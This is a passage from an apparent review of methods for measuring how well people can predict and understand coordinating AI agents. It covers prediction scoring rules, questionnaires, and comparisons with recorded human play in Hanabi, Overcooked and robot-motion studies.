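where *q<sub>j</sub>* is the probability a person gave to move *j*, and *o<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the agent made that move and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. With two options, a person who gave the correct move 95 per cent scores 0.005 and one who gave it 55 per cent scores 0.405. Giving 95 per cent to the wrong move scores 1.805.

Paying people in proportion to the probability they gave to the correct move rewards exaggeration. Someone who thinks left has a 60 per cent chance maximises their expected payment by claiming to be certain of it. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, that claim has an expected score of 0.80, compared with 0.48 for an honest answer.

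#### Partial credit for near misses

When an agent has many options, almost every prediction of its move may be wrong. Of the 86 people in the experiment by Koujalgi and colleagues, 10 correctly predicted the program's first move, 3 the second, 3 the third and 80 the fourth. Yet 62 per cent of people predicted the same square for the second move, and the program rated that square among its four best options. Koujalgi and colleagues propose two measures that give credit for such answers. Loss in value is the program's estimate of the value of its chosen move minus its estimate for the predicted move. Loss in rank is the number of places between the two moves in the program's ordering.

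A wrong prediction can be scored by how many ranks or how many points it falls below the agent's best option, and the two scores can differ a lot. Koujalgi and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which 124 people predicted which of four areas a computer-controlled tank would attack. In the first decision, the agent valued the options at 31, −28, −284 and −313 points. Predicting the second-best option is an error of one rank and 59 points, while predicting the third-best is an error of two ranks and 315 points.

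They also compare the agent's ranking of moves with a ranking based on how many people predicted each one. The standard formula for such comparisons, rank-biased overlap, gave only 0.57 out of 1 to a group in which everyone had predicted correctly. They changed the formula so that this group scored 1.

Giving partial credit for predictions added little. In the game with 36 squares, it produced one significant difference between groups that had seen different explanations of the program's play (*p* = 0.04), while plain accuracy showed none. In the game with four areas, neither scoring method showed a significant difference. The single result could easily be due to chance, because the researchers examined several predictions and several measures.

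Partial credit of this kind can mislead when it is used to study conventions. Suppose a robot values passing a pedestrian on the left at 0.50 and on the right at 0.49. A pedestrian who predicts "right" loses only 0.01 in value, but will walk straight into the robot. The two moves are close in value because they belong to different conventions that work equally well, and researchers want to detect when people confuse them.

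A better score is the payoff people would get by acting on their predictions. If *r*(*i*) is the best reply to a predicted move *i*, and the agent makes move *j*, the score is *u*(*j*, *r*(*i*)). The pedestrian then gets nothing for predicting the wrong side, while a cook who predicts the wrong onion but still leaves the path clear gets full credit.

### Opening moves that make the rest clear

People often see the start of a plan and have to work out the rest. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, define the *t*-predictability of a plan as the probability that an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first *t* actions correctly infers all the remaining ones:

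P<sub>t</sub> = P(a<sub>t+1</sub>, …, a<sub>T</sub> | S, G, a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>t</sub>).

Here S is the starting state, G is the goal and T is the number of actions in the plan. When *t* is 0, this is ordinary predictability. Legibility would be the probability of G given the first actions, but here the observer already knows G.

To estimate the probability, Fisac and colleagues assume that people's expectation of a route falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a robot has to visit several targets, and each extra unit of length divides a route's probability by *e* (about 2.72). If the routes remaining after one possible first stop have lengths of 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2, an observer will guess the shortest with a probability of 37 per cent. If the routes remaining after a different first stop have lengths of 10.5, 13 and 13, the probability is 86 per cent. A robot designed to be 1-predictable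 will choose the second of these first stops, even if that makes its whole trip longer.

Fisac and colleagues showed 200 people online a robot visiting none, one or two of five or six targets, then asked them to click on the remaining targets in the order they expected the robot to visit them. The share of people who got the order right correlated at 0.87 with the probability from the formula. Before seeing the robot visit any targets, people were best at predicting the one that took the shortest route. After seeing one visit, they were best at predicting the 1-predictable robot. After two, they predicted both the 1-predictable and 2-predictable robots better than the shortest-route robot, with no significant difference between the 1-predictable and 2-predictable robots. Many people found the 2-predictable robot's first moves strange, and some found them frustrating.

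In a second experiment, 14 people steered a toy robot to jam the sensors at a larger robot's third, fourth and fifth stops before the larger robot reached them. They succeeded more often when the larger robot was 1-predictable, and 12 of them preferred that robot to the one that took the shortest route. The researchers could also infer people's predictions from the order in which they jammed the sensors, without interrupting the task. Researchers using Overcooked could similarly record which pot a player heads for before the partner has committed to one.

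### Agents that nobody could predict perfectly

If an agent chooses at random, that limits how accurately anyone can predict its moves. If it makes move *j* with probability *p<sub>j</sub>*, nobody can be right more often than max *p<sub>j</sub>* on average. With ten identical levers, for example, even someone who has read a symmetry-invariant agent's code will predict its choice correctly only one time in ten. A researcher can estimate this limit by running the agent many times from the same position.

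The expected Brier score separates the agent's randomness from people's mistakes:

E[B] = (1 − Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub>²) + Σ<sub>j</sub> (q<sub>j</sub> − p<sub>j</sub>)².

The first term depends only on the agent, and the second is zero when people's probabilities are exactly right. If an agent goes left 70 per cent of the time, the first term is 0.42. Someone who answers 70 per cent scores 0.42 on average, and someone who answers 50 per cent scores 0.50.

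The researcher should report both terms. Subtracting the first shows whether people understand the agent, but an agent that chooses at random is still hard to coordinate with, even if people understand perfectly that it does so.

Hidden information can also make an agent that never randomises look random. Suppose a Hanabi agent hints red whenever its partner holds a playable red card, and otherwise discards. The partner can't see her own cards. If she has a 40 per cent chance of holding such a card, her best prediction is "discard", which will be right 60 per cent of the time. An onlooker who sees both hands could be right every time. To measure what a partner can predict, the researcher has to show participants only what a partner would see, and calculate the highest accuracy they could reach by averaging over the cards the partner might hold.

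### Choosing situations where conventions differ

In the experiment by Koujalgi and colleagues, nearly everyone predicted the fourth move correctly because it won the game. Anyone who knows the rules would expect a competent program to make that move, so a correct prediction is no evidence of whether the program follows the conventions people expect. A better test would use situations where rival conventions call for different moves of equal value.

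Suppose a Hanabi player wants her partner to play a red 3 and can hint either "red" or "3". Either hint would point out only that card, and the cards give no other reason to prefer one. She should say "red" if the convention is that colour hints mean "play", and "3" if it is that rank hints do. Each hint works with a partner who shares the convention, so skill at the game doesn't help an observer predict which one she will give.

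To find positions where the candidate conventions prescribe different moves, the researcher can write the conventions down and have a program compare their prescriptions in thousands of positions. The researcher should estimate each move's value from games with a partner who follows the convention that prescribes it. Otherwise a move may look worse only because the partner misunderstood it. Positions where one move is clearly the most common choice among people are especially useful, because they let the researcher see whether people expect the agent to follow human convention.

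Fisac and colleagues selected their situations in a similar way. They randomly generated 270 layouts of targets and kept the 176 in which all three robots took different routes. After dropping some confusing ones, they used the 15 for which the formula predicted the largest gains. Selecting layouts this way makes differences between the robots easier to detect, but also larger than they would be in randomly chosen layouts. For the same reason, the researcher should choose the situations before seeing any predictions.

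An invented example shows how much the choice matters. People predict the moves of two agents in 100 situations. In 80 of these, one move is plainly best, and in the other 20, two conventions prescribe different moves of equal value.

| | 80 obvious situations | 20 discriminating situations | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent E | 95% correct | 30% correct | 82% correct |
| Agent F | 80% correct | 70% correct | 78% correct |

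Agent E is more skilled and nearly always makes the best move, so people predict it more accurately overall. Agent F misses some obvious moves but usually follows the convention people expect. If the researcher reported only overall accuracy, E would seem to meet people's expectations better.

The overall ranking depends on the mix of situations. If a share *s* of them are discriminating, people's accuracy is 95 − 65*s* per cent for E and 80 − 10*s* per cent for F, so F ranks higher once *s* exceeds about 27 per cent. Overall accuracy doesn't measure conventions, but it is still useful for showing how often people will be surprised, provided that each kind of situation is as common in the test as in real play.

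The 30 per cent for agent E is also worse than the 50 per cent people would get by choosing between the two moves at random. They confidently expect the wrong convention, and if they act on their predictions, they will fail to coordinate with E in 14 of the 20 discriminating situations.

### Before and after people have seen the agent play

People learn an agent's habits as they play, so only the predictions they make beforehand measure their prior expectations. Agent E, which always follows the rival convention, violates those expectations more at first than an agent that switches between the conventions at random. But after a few games, people may notice E's habit and predict its moves almost perfectly, while their accuracy for the random agent would be 50 per cent throughout.

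Dragan and Srinivasa collected drawings before showing participants any video, so the drawings measure only prior expectations. Koujalgi and colleagues' participants had already watched three games, and Fisac and colleagues' participants saw the rest of the robot's route after each prediction, so both sets of results include some learning. To separate prior expectations from learning, a researcher can analyse only each person's first prediction, or show the agent's actual moves to one group and withhold them from another. Later tests should use new positions, because people may otherwise remember a particular answer without understanding the convention behind it.

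Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, found that watching a robot move made people significantly better at predicting its motion, but that the benefit depended on how natural the motion was. According to *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023), the natural motions imitated human ones and the unnatural motions were deliberately counter-intuitive. How much people learn from watching agents play may similarly depend on how natural the agents' conventions are. People could probably learn "a colour hint means save" in a few games, but they might take far longer to learn an arbitrary code that links each colour to a card position.

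### How far researchers have tested coordinating agents

Direct tests of this kind are rare for agents built to coordinate with people. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) notes that little empirical work has examined how an agent's predictability affects human-AI teams beyond what people report in surveys. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) had 66 people play with three agents, and still measured predictability with a question after each game. Shum and colleagues did ask people to predict moves in a cooperative setting, but to test whether their program reasoned as people do, not to compare how well people predicted different agents.

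The most informative evidence from a coordination game is indirect. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 87 people play Overcooked with two agents, one trained by self-play and the other with a varied group of partners. Some participants saw predictions of the agent's next three moves, made by a neural network trained on that agent's earlier games. Others saw random predictions or none.

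Showing people the trained network's predictions significantly raised team rewards in four of the five kitchens, while showing random predictions did not. People in those four kitchens must therefore have been failing to anticipate moves that mattered. The fifth kitchen had an obvious division of labour and the cooks hardly crossed paths, so foreseeing the partner's moves was of little use. The gain from showing accurate predictions could serve as a measure, but it is zero both when people can already predict the agent and when predicting the agent makes no difference to the task.

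Wang and colleagues also describe a situation where two routes were reasonable and the two agents chose different ones, which is the kind of situation a prediction test needs. They asked people to rate how well they could predict their partner, but didn't record which route people expected.

The network's accuracy cannot replace human predictions, because the network was trained on hundreds of thousands of steps of play and could learn an arbitrary code that no person would expect. In games with people, it predicted the moves of the agent trained with varied partners more accurately than those of the self-play agent in every kitchen. Its accuracy ranged from 77 to 87 per cent for the first agent and from 60 to 82 per cent for the second, depending on the kitchen.

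Research on explaining language models also often uses a model in place of human predictors. In this research, simulatability means how accurately people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) estimates it by training a second model to make the predictions. That may be adequate for comparing explanations, but using it to test conventions would require assuming that the second model shares people's expectations.

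Experiments that pair people with language models or other programs have asked people for predictions, mostly in games without rival conventions. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) asked people to predict whether a partner would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does. Nearly half expected cooperation and cooperated themselves, whether they were told the partner was an AI or a human. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) asked why some people chose zero against language models in a competitive number-guessing game. Six expected the models to reason their way to zero, and four expected the models to cooperate. These numbers are very small, but they show that people can predict the same move for different reasons. The two groups might make different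 predictions in a coordination game, where reasoning ability alone does not determine which convention an agent will follow.

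## Asking people to rate how legible and predictable an agent is

Letting people play with an agent and then asking how well they understood it takes much less work than a prediction test, which needs carefully chosen positions and a correct answer for each one. People's answers can reflect habits of the agent that no test designer thought to include, but they can also reflect how the game went or how much people enjoyed it.

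### Writing the questions

Many of the questions come from research on robots. Guy Hoffman's *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration* (2019) proposes ways to measure fluency, which Hoffman defines as the "coordinated meshing of joint activities between members of a well-synchronized team". Some are objective measures of timing, and others are questions for people about teamwork, trust and their impression of the robot. Siu, Peña and colleagues adapted most of their questions from Hoffman's work for *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), the first study to measure people's preferences between a learned and a rule-based Hanabi agent.

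After each game, participants rated 12 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). After playing with both agents, they answered eight questions comparing the two, again on a seven-point scale. The researchers linked some of the questions to particular qualities.

| Quality | Statements after each game | Comparisons after both agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | "The agent and I have good teamwork" | none |
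| Legibility | "I understand the agent's intentions"; "The agent does not understand my intentions" | which agent the person understood more, and which understood the person better |
| Predictability | "The agent is not a reliable teammate" | which agent was more reliable |
| Trust | "I do not trust the agent" | which agent the person trusted more |

Mixing positive and negative statements guards against bias from people who agree with everything. Before combining the answers, a researcher reverses the scores for the negative statements, so that on a scale from 1 to 7, a 2 becomes 8 − 2 = 6.

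A single statement is a noisy measure, so psychologists often average people's ratings of several. For *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) started from eight qualities of a good partner in joint work, such as making its intentions obvious and being dependable, and wrote 15 statements for people to rate from 1 to 6. They dropped one, about whether the partner could tell that the two of them had different approaches to the goal, because answers to it fitted poorly with the rest and people felt less sure how to answer it. This made the scale more consistent, but it removed a statement that comes close to measuring whether people thought the partner noticed a clash of conventions.

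Researchers usually report consistency as Cronbach's alpha. If *k* statements vary about equally and have an average correlation of *r* with one another, then

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The 14 remaining statements had an average alpha of 0.93, which corresponds to an average correlation between statements of about 0.49. Three statements with the same correlation would have an alpha of only 0.74, so a high alpha partly reflects the length of the questionnaire. A high alpha also doesn't establish what the statements measure. When 133 drivers of electric cars used the scale to rate Tesla's trip planner, alpha was 0.91, even though a trip planner does little to coordinate with anyone.

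### Making the comparison fair

People may rate a partner differently if they know what it is or which agent the researchers favour, so Siu and colleagues didn't tell participants which agent they were playing with. But the researchers knew, and they ran the sessions by video call, so they could have influenced the answers without meaning to.

People can also recognize an agent by its speed. In a Hanabi experiment from *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), people could be paired with either humans or agents. All players had random usernames, and the agents waited longer before moves they were less certain about. Attig and colleagues hid whether the partner was human or artificial during play, but told people before they filled in the questionnaire. Differences between the ratings of human and artificial partners may therefore partly reflect people's attitudes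 to machines in general.

The order of the agents matters because people improve with practice. Suppose practice adds two points in the second set of games. If everyone plays with agent A first, agent B will seem two points better than it is. Having half the participants start with B, which is called counterbalancing, cancels out the advantage. Counterbalancing works less well for ratings if playing with one agent first affects opinions of the second agent more than playing with the other first does. For example, an infuriating first partner may make any second partner look good.

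The analysis also has to allow for the fact that some people give high ratings to everything. A mixed-effects model does this by giving each person a separate baseline. In a simplified version of the model that Siu and colleagues used, the rating that person *i* gives after game *g* is

R<sub>ig</sub> = β₀ + β₁A<sub>ig</sub> + β₂E<sub>i</sub> + β₃A<sub>ig</sub>E<sub>i</sub> + u<sub>i</sub> + ε<sub>ig</sub>.

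A is 1 if the partner was Other-Play and 0 if it was SmartBot, E is the person's experience, *u* is the person's baseline and ε is what remains unexplained. The coefficient β₃ measures how much the gap between the agents' ratings changes with each extra point of experience. If β₁ were 1 and β₃ were −0.5, a beginner with an experience of 1 would rate Other-Play half a point above SmartBot, and an expert with an experience of 7 would rate it 2.5 points below. The full model also included the set of games and the position of each game within its set.

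### Other-Play against SmartBot

Siu and colleagues expected people to score higher with Other-Play than with SmartBot, and to prefer it. Other-Play had the best published results with unfamiliar AI partners, and SmartBot was the highest-scoring rule-based agent in self-play. After a practice game, each of the 29 participants played three games with one agent and three with the other. Nineteen participants rated their own experience of Hanabi above 5 on a scale of 1 to 7, and the paper calls them experts.

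The scores did not differ significantly between the agents (*p* = 0.709), but 29 people may be too few to detect a difference of a point or two. The researchers also let the decks vary, which made the scores noisier but tested the agents on more than the couple of deals that Hu and colleagues had used. Scores were higher in the second set of games than in the first (*p* = 0.009), and there was weaker evidence of improvement within each set (*p* = 0.061). People were evidently learning, so they rated the agents while still getting used to them.

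When people compared the two agents directly, the average answer favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions, including those about trust, understanding and reliability. People were divided on the eighth, which was about mental workload. The seven results remained significant after a correction for asking eight questions, which requires the smallest *p*-value to be below 0.05/8, the next below 0.05/7, and so on. An article by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, states that all 29 participants preferred SmartBot, but the paper claims only that they did on average.

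Most of the hostility toward Other-Play came from experts. Novices rated the two agents about equally after each game, and novices and experts didn't differ significantly in their ratings of SmartBot. But experts rated Other-Play more than one standard deviation lower than novices did on teamwork, comfort, how well they understood the agent and how well it understood them. They also rated the team's play with it about three quarters of a standard deviation lower.

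Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide quickly by recognising familiar situations, and that an agent with unfamiliar habits makes their knowledge useless. They add that experience correlated significantly with score for SmartBot but not for Other-Play. This is weak support because the two correlations, 0.25 and 0.19, are too close to show a real difference.

Some people preferred SmartBot even though they had done far better with Other-Play. Three participants scored 24 out of 25 in a game with Other-Play, one of them twice, and all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. The table shows their totals over three games (maximum 75), along with those of the participant with the highest total over all six games.

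| Participant | First partner | Total with Other-Play | Total with SmartBot | Preference for SmartBot (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Other-Play | 57 | 28 | 7 |
| 19 | SmartBot | 68 | 48 | 7 |
| 20 | Other-Play | 70 | 35 | 7 |
| 2 | Other-Play | 68 | 54 | 6 |

Practice can't explain these results, since three of the four played with SmartBot second, when they had more experience. They also had a reason to care about points, because the highest scorer in the study won an extra $50. The results show that someone can score very well with a partner and still strongly prefer a different one, but they don't show what is typical, because these four people were picked for their high scores.

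The study compared one learned agent with one rule-based agent, so it can't show that people prefer rule-based agents in general. Researchers have since treated Other-Play as an agent that people are known to dislike. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), for instance, includes a version of it as a reference point for poor human ratings.

### What the answers measure

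"Reliable" is a poor substitute for "predictable". A Hanabi partner who always throws away the card you have just hinted at is predictable but unreliable, and someone who rates that partner as unreliable is complaining about bad play. The results also depended on how people were asked about reliability. When people rated a statement about it after single games, the type of agent had no significant effect, although experts gave lower ratings than novices. When they compared the agents directly, they found SmartBot more reliable. Direct comparison may be more sensitive, or people's overall preference may have influenced their answer.

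The statement "I understand the agent's intentions" fits the definition of legibility that Dragan and colleagues use. "The agent does not understand my intentions" is about whether the agent can infer the person's intentions, and people could agree with it simply because the agent ignored their hints. One participant complained about Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." This complaint is useful evidence of how the agent responds to human conventions, but the agent's own hints could still be easy to read.

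A player may also expect a hint about rank but immediately understand one about red, or learn that an agent always discards its oldest card without knowing why. A questionnaire, like a prediction test, should therefore ask separately what the agent would do and why it did it.

People may also answer every question according to how the game went. In this experiment, the final score had only a limited influence. It correlated at about 0.28 with ratings of how well the team played and how well the game went, accounting for about 8 per cent of the variation in them. Ratings of the agent's own play weren't significantly correlated with the score. But people also judged SmartBot to be the better Hanabi player and to understand the game better, although the scores don't support this. Their dislike of Other-Play's habits may have lowered their ratings of its skill. Or they may have disliked it because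 it seemed unskilled, since an agent can make obvious blunders that lose few points.

A researcher can reduce the influence of the result by stopping the game halfway to ask for ratings, or by adjusting for the score in the analysis. Suppose ratings rise by 0.1 for each point scored, and agent A earns five points more than agent B. If people had no other reason to prefer either agent, A's rating should be 0.5 higher. If it is only 0.3 higher, people like A less than its score would predict. But if A scores more because people understand its hints, part of the 0.5 is due to its conventions, and the adjustment removes some of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

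The workload question had a different problem. Some people reported little mental effort with Other-Play because they had given up on working with it. A low workload rating can therefore mean either that an agent's hints were clear or that people had stopped trying to understand them.

### Feeling that you understand an agent

People may sincerely report that they understand an agent and still be unable to predict it. For example, most people would probably call the invented agent E predictable because they foresaw nearly all of its obvious moves, which were the most common kind. Their rating would describe the game as a whole fairly well, but it would not show how poorly they predicted the moves that depend on a convention.

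In the opposite mismatch, people can predict an agent but find it strange, as many did with the 2-predictable robot that Fisac and colleagues tested. If people had rated it after its odd first moves, they might well have called it less predictable than the robot that took the shortest route.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem with evaluations of AI systems that explain their advice. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, people's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they made decisions with an AI. Testing whether people could predict the AI's answers was no substitute for testing them on real decisions either. These findings are a good reason not to assume that ratings, predictions and results will agree. However, neither finding directly compares how well people feel they understand an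 AI with how well they do when tested, and making decisions with an adviser is different from coordinating with a partner.

To test whether predictability ratings match how well people can predict an agent's conventions, a researcher could have the same people play with several agents, rate each one's predictability, and then predict its moves in new positions where rival conventions differ. The ratings could be useful for comparing agents even if individual ratings are unreliable. Suppose one agent is truly one point more predictable than another on the rating scale, and each rating contains random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. One person's ratings would put the agents in the right order only 68 per cent of the time, but the averages of 30 people's ratings would do so more than 99 per cent of the time.

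Averaging ratings doesn't remove errors that people share. If everyone rates the weaker player as less predictable because it plays badly, a larger sample will only make the wrong ranking look more certain. A study can test for this by including a weak agent with familiar conventions and a strong agent with strange ones. If people rate the strong agent as more predictable but predict the weak one more accurately, the ratings mostly reflect skill.

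### Ratings in recent studies

In the Hanabi part of Attig and colleagues' work, 94 students played two games with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent called Piers whose rules came from human strategies, and an agent called Rainbow that had learned by playing with Piers. The table gives average ratings on the six-point scale. The last two rows come from a second questionnaire, about feeling like a team.

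| | Person | Piers | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperativity (14 statements) | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Predictability statement alone | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

People rated a human partner slightly higher than Piers overall, but they did not rate the human as more predictable. An average over the 14 statements would have hidden this, so researchers interested in conventions should also report the ratings for each statement. Rainbow got much lower ratings on everything except the participants' own contribution. People apparently blamed their partner when cooperation went badly, although in Hanabi either player can be at fault for a misread hint.

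Rainbow's low predictability rating could still be due to weak play. Attig and colleagues expected it to make more mistakes with people, because agents trained with a single partner tend to play badly with others. For Piers, cooperativity ratings correlated at 0.76 with ratings of how transparent, understandable and predictable the partner seemed, and also at 0.76 with ratings of how competent it seemed. For Rainbow, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.67. Cooperativity ratings thus correlated with perceived skill at least as strongly as with perceived predictability. People filled in all the scales in one sitting, which may have inflated the correlations. Attig and colleagues leave it to later work to link their scales to task performance.

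Studies that introduce a new agent more often report both ratings and scores. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) set up an early version of this procedure for Overcooked. Its 130 participants rated how well they understood the agent's intentions, how much it contributed and how well the team worked. They then ranked two agents on fluency, understanding and preference. People preferred the researchers' own agent.

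*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* follows a similar plan in a cooking game where players see only the squares around them. The 66 participants played with three anonymous agents in random order. They filled in a survey with six categories after each agent, then ranked all three by how easy they were to cooperate with. The new agent, PIP, earned the highest reward with people, was ranked first most often, and got the best average rating in every category, including predictability.

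Ratings are weak evidence about an agent's conventions when every measure favours the same agent. PIP was also a more effective player than the two agents people compared it with. With AI partners in the most open kitchen, it earned 249 points, while the better of those two earned about 166. People may have rated PIP as predictable because it followed conventions they expected, or because it got more food delivered. Comparing ratings from games in which the agents earned similar rewards would help separate these explanations.

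*Controllable Complementarity* reduces the questionnaire to a single choice. In the first experiment, 59 people played 45-second rounds of Overcooked with two agents in turn and said which they preferred. Each person did this ten times, twice in each of five kitchens. A forced choice is quick and avoids differences in how people use rating scales, but it doesn't show whether people preferred an agent because it was more predictable, because it was faster, or because it stayed out of the way.

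The 590 choices also contain less information than 590 independent ones, because a person who likes one agent in the first kitchen will probably like it in the next. If each person makes ten choices and the correlation between any two of them is 0.2, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times what it would be with independent choices, so the 590 choices contain about as much information as 211 independent ones.

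In the second experiment, some people could control their partner by encouraging or discouraging actions such as delivering dishes. They found the partner more effective and enjoyable when they had this control. Someone who has just told a partner not to deliver dishes can better predict what it will do, which may explain part of the effect. But people may also like being in charge, and an overall rating of the partner can't distinguish these two explanations.

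### What a rating can establish that a score cannot

A rating can reveal that an agent breaks people's expectations even when the team does well. Suppose two agents each average 16 points with people. One gives hints that people understand at once. The other uses colour hints to mean "save this card", and people reach 16 only after they stop trusting its colour hints and work out more for themselves. People would probably say they understood the second agent much less than the first.

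Ratings can also show whose expectations an agent breaks. Everyone has some reason to mark down an agent that is bad at the game, but if an agent violates conventions that only experienced players know, experts should object more than novices, as they did with Other-Play. This pattern isn't conclusive, since experts are also better at spotting mistakes. A better test would be to recruit two groups of equally skilled players who have learned different conventions. If each group gives higher ratings to the agent that follows that group's conventions, a difference in the agents' skill can't explain the result.

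Only a score can measure how much a mismatch hurts performance, because people may dislike a strange hint that does no harm or fail to notice a misunderstanding that loses the game. A partner can also be easy to understand but of little use. For example, a Hanabi agent that gave two literal hints for every card, one for colour and one for rank, would confuse nobody but would soon run out of hint tokens.

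Replaying the game with the player can help identify which convention caused the trouble, which neither an overall rating nor a score can do. The researcher asks the player to mark each of the agent's moves that surprised them and to say what they had expected instead. If most of the marks fall on colour hints, and players say they took those hints to mean "play", the researcher has found a specific convention that the agent and its partners don't share. Memory and knowledge of the outcome can distort these answers, so the replay should follow soon after the game and hide each later move until the player has answered.

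## Comparing an agent's moves with recorded human play

Records of past games contain a single human choice in each of many thousands of situations, whereas a one-shot experiment collects many people's choices in a few situations. Using records also avoids the need to recruit new players. A researcher can place an agent in a recorded player's position at each turn and count how often it chooses the same move.

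### Replaying a game

A program replays a recorded game from one player's point of view. At each of that player's turns, it shows the agent everything the player could see, including the moves so far, and stores the probability the agent gives to every legal move. The program then plays the person's move, even if the agent preferred another. Illegal moves should get a probability of zero before scoring, as in *Otter* (2026), which describes a program that predicts human chess moves.

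Top-1 agreement is the share of turns on which the agent's most probable move is the person's move. Top-*k* agreement is the share on which the person's move is among the agent's *k* most probable moves. Suppose a Hanabi agent's three most probable moves are, in order, hinting red, playing its newest card and discarding its oldest. If the person discarded the oldest card, the turn counts towards top-3 agreement but not top-1 or top-2.

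Cross-entropy uses the probabilities themselves. Over N turns it is

L = −(1/N) Σ<sub>t</sub> ln q<sub>t</sub>(h<sub>t</sub>),

where *h<sub>t</sub>* is the person's move on turn *t* and *q<sub>t</sub>*(*h<sub>t</sub>*) is the probability the agent gave it. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. Lower is better, and an agent that was always certain and always right would score zero.

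Some studies also report the average of *q<sub>t</sub>*(*h<sub>t</sub>*), which *UniMaia* (2026), another chess study, calls expected accuracy. This average is how often the agent would match people's moves if it drew its moves at random from its probabilities, so it corresponds to M in one-shot games.

### Why confidence changes the loss

The table compares three agents on turns with 20 legal moves. On each turn, the first two give their highest probability to the same move, which is the one the human played 63 per cent of the time. They spread the rest of their probability evenly over the other 19 moves.

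| Agent | Top-1 agreement | Expected accuracy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its favourite 0.999 | 63% | 63% | 3.65 |
| Gives its favourite 0.63 | 63% | 40% | 1.75 |
| Gives every move 0.05 | 5% | 5% | 3.00 |

When the first agent is wrong, it has given the human move a probability of only 0.001/19, for a loss of 9.85 nats. This happens on 37 per cent of turns, which add about 3.65 nats (0.37 × 9.85) to its average loss and account for nearly all of it. The second agent loses 3.94 nats when it is wrong and 0.46 when it is right, for an average of 1.75. The first agent's average loss is worse than that of blind guessing, although it matches people more than twelve times as often. Expected accuracy is biased the other way, towards the overconfident first agent.

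An agent trained to earn points isn't trained to estimate how likely a person is to make each move, and it may put nearly all its probability on one move just because that move earns slightly more. Its raw cross-entropy therefore depends both on how far its choices differ from people's and on how concentrated its probabilities are. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) make the related point in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* that chess models' probabilities may not be comparable, particularly after a designer adds a search for good moves.

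A researcher can remove much of the difference in confidence by recalibrating each agent. A common method replaces every probability *q*(*a*) with

q<sub>T</sub>(a) = q(a)<sup>1/T</sup> / Σ<sub>b</sub> q(b)<sup>1/T</sup>.

A T above 1 makes the agent less confident, and a T below 1 makes it more confident. The researcher picks the T that gives the lowest loss on one set of human games, then reports the loss on another set. For the overconfident agent, a T of about 2.8 lowers a probability of 0.999 to 0.63 and the loss to 1.75. The ranking of the moves stays the same, so top-*k* agreement doesn't change.

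After recalibration, two agents with the same top-1 agreement can still have different losses. When their first choices differ from the human move, an agent that usually ranks that move second will have a lower loss than one that may rank it anywhere. But a single temperature T cannot correct an agent that is overconfident about hints and underconfident about discards.

Rule-based agents such as SmartBot choose one move and give every other move zero probability, so a single disagreement with the human player makes their loss infinite. To avoid this, the researcher can give the chosen move a probability equal to the agent's top-1 agreement on other games and divide the remainder among the other moves. The loss then depends on little besides top-1 agreement, so it adds almost no information.

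### How AH2AC2 built its human proxies

Researchers can also check a human proxy by comparing its moves with recorded human play. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built four proxies for a Hanabi benchmark called AH2AC2, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. Other research teams can test their agents with the proxies online, but cannot download them to train against.

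The two-player proxies are based on 101,096 games from hanab.live, a platform whose community teaches a system of conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues first trained clones to predict each player's next move from what that player had seen. The clones averaged about 19 points when playing with copies of themselves, but one clone lost all three lives, and so scored zero, in 11 per cent of games, and the other did so in 18 per cent.

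The second step was reinforcement learning in self-play. To keep each clone from drifting away from human play, the training minimised

(1 − λ) × (loss for playing badly) + λ × D(clone, proxy),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the proxy's probabilities move away from the clone's. The weight λ was 0.3 for one proxy and 0.2 for the other. After this step the proxies averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points, and lost all their lives in at most one game in a thousand.

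Both proxies matched 63 per cent of human moves in games held back from training, a few percentage points less than the clones. The human move was among their top two choices 82 per cent of the time and among their top four 95 per cent. The three-player proxies, which had less than half as many training games and more moves to choose between, matched 43 and 44 per cent.

Dizdarević and colleagues also compared the proxies with people on overall habits rather than move by move. When a hint token was available, people hinted on 47 per cent of turns and the two proxies on 45 and 48 per cent. Information per played card is the share of a card's two attributes, colour and rank, that the player knows when playing it. It was 0.44 for people and 0.43 and 0.44 for the proxies.

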